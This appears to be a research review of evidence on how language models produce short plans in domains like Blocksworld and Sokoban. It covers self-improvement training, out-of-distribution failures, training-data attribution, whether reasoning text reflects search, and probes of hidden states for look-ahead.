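Gieselmann, von Huelsen and colleagues at Amazon have made that comparison with a similar model, SiGPlan, in *Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation*. They first trained SiGPlan on lama-first's plans for 100,000 problems in each of four domains. These plans were often much longer than necessary.

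The researchers then improved the model over 15 rounds. In each round, the model generated 200 plans for each of 2,000 training problems, and a program discarded the invalid ones. The program then merged the valid plans for each problem into a graph of all the states they passed through and found the shortest route from start to goal. The researchers then trained the model on the shortest plan found so far for each problem.

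Merging plans can produce a plan shorter than any the model wrote. Suppose one plan reaches a state after 10 actions and needs 30 more, while another reaches the same state after 18 actions and needs 14 more. The plans have 40 and 32 actions, but the first 10 actions of the first plan followed by the last 14 of the second make a plan of 24.

The table gives each domain's average plan length on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The model wrote ten plans for each problem, and the shortest valid one counted.

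| Domain | Teacher, lama-first | Model trained only on the teacher's plans | Model after 15 rounds | Anytime LAMA, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 79.4 | 69.0 | 41.9 | 44.9 |
| Logistics | 165.3 | 161.9 | 146.1 | 160.9 |
| Labyrinth | 25.8 | 25.0 | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| Sokoban | 149.1 | 134.3 | 118.8 | 143.4 |

Each average covers only the problems that the system solved. This matters most in Sokoban, where the final model solved 94% of the problems and the planners solved all of them. The model solved about 99% in the other three domains.

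The final model's Blocksworld plans were on average 47% shorter than its teacher's, so it was not simply reproducing the plans its teacher would have written. It also could not have memorised shorter plans for these problems, because none of the test problems were in its training data. Like PlanGPT, it receives no description of the actions, which leaves procedure recall as the explanation. The model may still build its plans from fragments of its teacher's, but it needs a learned method to choose fragments that fit a new problem.

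Before the first round of improvement, the model's plans were already 13% shorter than its teacher's. Choosing the shortest of ten plans probably accounts for much of this difference. With 1,000 plans to choose from, the same model's average plan length fell further, to 59.9 actions.

An optimal planner with a 48-hour limit found the optimal plan lengths for many of the problems. On the 625 Blocksworld problems that every method solved, optimal plans averaged 30.1 actions, compared with 52.5 for lama-first, 30.5 for anytime LAMA and 30.8 for the final model. With 1,000 plans per problem, the model's average fell to 30.2, and 96% of its plans were optimal. Its advantage over anytime LAMA therefore came from the harder problems in the rest of the test set, where its plans averaged about 59 actions and LAMA's about 69.

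These figures also cast doubt on anytime LAMA's results in the experiment by Göbel and colleagues. Here, it shortened lama-first's plans by 42% and came within about 1% of the optimum. In their group 10–20, where plans were similarly long, it shortened them by only about 6%. Göbel and colleagues allowed three minutes instead of 20, and the 625 problems are the easier ones. Even so, the contrast makes it more likely that their planner performed far below its potential.

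The trained model took half a second per problem on average, while anytime LAMA took about 16 minutes. The model wrote no reasoning and did not search through alternatives before answering, because the shortening had happened during training. A learned procedure can therefore be enough to match an anytime planner on plan length, a result that surprised Göbel and colleagues when they saw it in Claude Haiku 4.5.

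Gieselmann and colleagues also tested how well a model can learn from optimal plans, using plans that Slaney and Thiébaux's optimal solver produced for nearly a million Blocksworld problems with 3 to 100 blocks. On new problems with 11 to 25 blocks, 98.7% of the model's plans were optimal. With 26 to 100 blocks, 39% were optimal, but the average plan was less than 2% longer than optimal.

Because the training data are known, we can estimate how much recalling plans from training could have contributed to this. If the training problems were spread evenly over the sizes, the model saw about 10,000 with ten blocks. A random new problem of that size would have about a one-in-100,000 chance of sharing its structure with any of them.

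### Failures outside the training distribution

SiGPlan's test problems came from the same distribution as its training problems. Models of this kind do much worse on test problems that differ from their training problems.

In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned the open-weight language model Qwen2-7B on 4,000 problems in each of eight domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. Their prompts described the actions in English, so this model could in principle have planned from the description.

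The model's answers were valid 98.5% of the time on new Blocksworld problems with plans of the same lengths, but only 13.5% of the time on problems that needed 17 to 32 actions. In two domains that weren't in the fine-tuning data, and in renamed versions of Blocksworld and Logistics, none of its plans were valid. On the renamed problems, the model often repeated irrelevant actions from the domains it had trained on.

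An accumulation of random mistakes can't explain the drop on longer plans. If all the plans in the first test had 3 actions and all those in the second had 32, a constant error rate per action would reduce the success rate from 98.5% to about 85%, and with more realistic lengths the drop would be even smaller. The model seems to have learned a procedure that works only for plans of familiar lengths. When the researchers gave one version of the model the first 15 actions of each long plan, its success rate over all eight domains rose from 24% to 54%.

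Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, helped a little. An invalid plan earned partial credit based on the longest run of consecutive actions it shared with a reference plan. After training on a tenth of the long problems, the model solved 41.5% of the rest, up from 34.8%. Its success rate in the two new domains rose from zero to 12.5%.

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 40,000 problems and plans from ten domains. The model solved 82.9% of new problems in those domains and none of 500 problems in two other domains. Its plans in the new domains used mostly permitted actions, but they went in circles or wandered without approaching the goal.

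When Belcamino and colleagues removed step numbers and brackets from the training plans, the model's success rate in Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%. The drop may partly reflect unstable training, since even with the original format the rate was 96% after one pass through the data, 50% after two and 90% after three. When each problem had its own random names in both training and testing, the model solved all 100 Blocksworld problems, so it did not need familiar words to solve them.

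These results suggest that a system relying only on learned procedures would do very well on familiar problems and solve almost no others. The best general models don't fit this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved most renamed tasks even in domains it never identified. But these models were trained on far more varied data, so they may have procedures that transfer to many domains. Claude Haiku 4.5 can't be compared in this way because nobody has published the necessary tests outside familiar domains.

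### Training on a model's own solutions

A general model can also improve without a teacher. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, 1,000 tasks in each of three domains. They fine-tuned it on its own valid answers, including the reasoning, and repeated the process with the resulting model. When they had several valid answers to a task, they kept the one with the shortest plan.

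After five generations, the model solved 154 of the Blocksworld tasks on average, up from 52. It solved about five times as many tasks as it originally had in Rovers, and three times as many in Sokoban. The first model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 actions, whereas the fifth generation found many with up to 35. The later plans were longer because the model was solving tasks that need longer plans, so their length doesn't mean the model had become less efficient. When two generations solved the same task, their plans were often the same length, with no clear trend.

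SiGPlan's plans became much shorter even though it also learned from its own best answers. It had more room for improvement because its teacher's Blocksworld plans were so long. It also chose from 200 plans per problem in each round and could combine parts of different plans, which is a much stronger method than keeping the shortest of a few similar plans.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same tasks, so remembering plans from training could explain some of its success. Yet the fifth generation of the model had trained on 356 solutions, at most one per task, and solved only 154 tasks, so it failed on more than half of the tasks whose solutions were in its fine-tuning data. This suggests that a model can't necessarily reproduce a plan it has seen in training.

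Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, studied which kinds of training data help a model learn a domain's rules. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on records of actions and their results in 13 planning domains, then had it list every permitted action in new situations. With the same amount of training, the model was more accurate in 12 of the domains when it trained on 1,600 different examples instead of repeating 50. In Blocksworld, the gain was 18 percentage points. A model that only memorised its examples should not benefit in this way.

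As in the experiments with longer plans, what the model learned depended on the lengths of the sequences it trained on. A model trained only on sequences of six actions got 35% of the Blocksworld answers right, compared with 77% for one trained on sequences of two, four and six. Long and colleagues did not ask their models to write plans, so the study provides no evidence about plan length.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

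Training-data attribution estimates which documents made a model more likely to give a particular answer. The most direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers use an approximation instead:

influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(document)

The two gradients, marked ∇, give the directions of parameter change that would make the answer and the document, respectively, more likely. If the directions are similar, learning from the document also makes the answer more likely. The matrix H measures how sharply the model's error on its whole training set changes in each direction. Dividing by it gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply increase that error.

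Ruis and colleagues used this method to trace factual answers to documents containing those answers, and mathematical answers to documents showing how to do the calculation. A similar study of Blocksworld could distinguish plan recall from procedure recall. Plans that depended mainly on documents containing the same plan or a close variant would point to plan recall, while procedure recall would be more likely if the same explanations, programs and worked examples influenced the plans for many different instances.

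Planning would be harder to identify from the most influential documents, because even if they were about general reasoning or unrelated problems, as we might expect, the model could have learned a useful procedure from them. The method can also miss the decisive document if researchers examine only a sample of the training data, as Ruis and colleagues did.

No published study seems to have applied attribution to planning tasks. Outsiders can't apply it to Claude, Gemini or GPT, because it requires the model's parameters and training data. SiGPlan would be a practical place to start, since its training data consist entirely of known plans.

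### Reasoning text as evidence of search

Models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro learned in training to write reasoning that can look like a record of a search, with false starts and corrections. This reasoning may therefore not describe how they reached the answer.

In one experiment, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn took correct plans and inserted actions that belonged later in the plan, each followed by a marker labelling it as wrong. A model trained on these examples can learn to write a wrong action and then retract it, which looks like search even though no search produced the mistakes in the training data.

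The model trained on these flawed plans solved 99.7% of new problems similar to its training problems, compared with 99.5% for a model trained on clean plans. On problems that needed longer plans, it solved 32.6%, while the model trained on clean plans solved 35.0%. It recognised nearly all wrong steps in tests, but this didn't help it find valid plans. The mistakes were labelled, so this is a mild case of training on incorrect reasoning. Still, visible corrections in a model's text are weak evidence that it searched for the answer.

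Stating the rules accurately doesn't guarantee good planning either. In another version, the model learned to write down each action's conditions and effects. In the two new domains, every plan it then wrote followed the rules, but none reached the goal.

The amount of reasoning a model does is also hard to interpret. In work by Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, the number of solved tasks rose severalfold while the average amount of reasoning barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro used a steady number of tokens per action, which likewise does not show where its procedure came from.

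Reasoning text is more informative when it contains something the prompt did not supply. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified by name a domain whose terms were all random strings. The domain must have been in its training data, so it is at least possible that the model recalled a procedure for solving it.

### Reading answers from hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain relevant information, whether or not the model uses it.

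In July 2026, Huang and colleagues found weaknesses in open models by asking them questions about planning tasks. They also used probes on several sizes of Qwen3.5, comparing the probe with the model at judging whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong, which the paper describes as a failure to express information that the model has internally.

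The published averages are enough to fill in the remaining cases.

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated answer right | 34% | 16% |
| Model's stated answer wrong | 32% | 18% |

If the probe and the model were right or wrong independently of each other, both would be right in 33% of cases and only the probe in another 33%. The observed figures are almost the same. The hidden states contain useful information, but these averages give little evidence that the model uses it to answer. The relationship could be stronger within individual types of question.

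The probe was most accurate, at 88%, on questions about what an action changes. It reached only about 58% on questions about landmarks and about which actions can ever become possible. The answers to these questions depend on many possible sequences of actions, so a system that explored those sequences internally should do better on them.

Another experiment, with the 27-billion-parameter version, supports the same conclusion. The model answered 57% of questions about reachable situations correctly on its own and 70% when the prompt included a complete list of those situations. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it got only 35% right, so it was better at using the results of a search than at producing them.

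The probe only evaluates proposed answers. It doesn't test whether the model represents a plan internally, and it can't distinguish between the three explanations for a short plan.

### Signs of planning ahead

Other probes test whether a model's hidden states contain actions it hasn't written yet. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two older open models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, on Blocksworld problems with up to six blocks and six steps. The models filled in which block to pick up or where to put it, and got the whole plan right in just over 60% of the hardest problems. The researchers studied 400 of these successes.

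At the first step, a probe could predict the model's choice at the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing at random among six colours. The model may therefore have prepared some of its later choices in advance, but part of the result has simpler explanations. The last step of an optimal plan usually puts a block where the goal requires it, so the probe could have learned to guess that step from information about the goal. The 51% figure is also the highest accuracy the researchers found, and the test set had only 80 examples.

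Men and colleagues also blocked the model's access to the steps it had already taken. Restoring access to only the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth choice by 0.24. They interpret this as evidence against greedy planning, but a greedy planner, which considers only its next move, would also need information about earlier moves because they determine where the blocks are now.

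A newer study of a different task found weaker traces of long plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a navigation task with four possible moves. A probe predicted the next move with 66% accuracy, but the best probe predicted a sequence of five moves with only 7.3% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but it is a very weak baseline. Sensible routes often repeat a move, so guessing the most common sequences would be a stronger one.

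Controls can help show whether a probe has found anything specific to planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text. By eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was. A probe that can predict a much later action in a planning task has therefore found information that ordinary text doesn't usually provide. But a failed probe doesn't prove that a model isn't planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) obtained inconclusive results even with more complex probes trained separately for each distance.

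The clearest examples come from networks that each learned to look ahead in a single game. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), researchers found good future moves represented inside Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, and sequences of box moves inside a network that plays Sokoban.

Look-ahead alone therefore can't distinguish between the three explanations. A model reciting a memorised plan may represent later actions before it writes them. A learned procedure for one domain can also include looking ahead, as it does in the game-playing networks. On a large new instance, where plan recall is already unlikely, look-ahead would show that the model's method takes future actions into account, but not whether the model had learned that method for Blocksworld or worked it out from the description.
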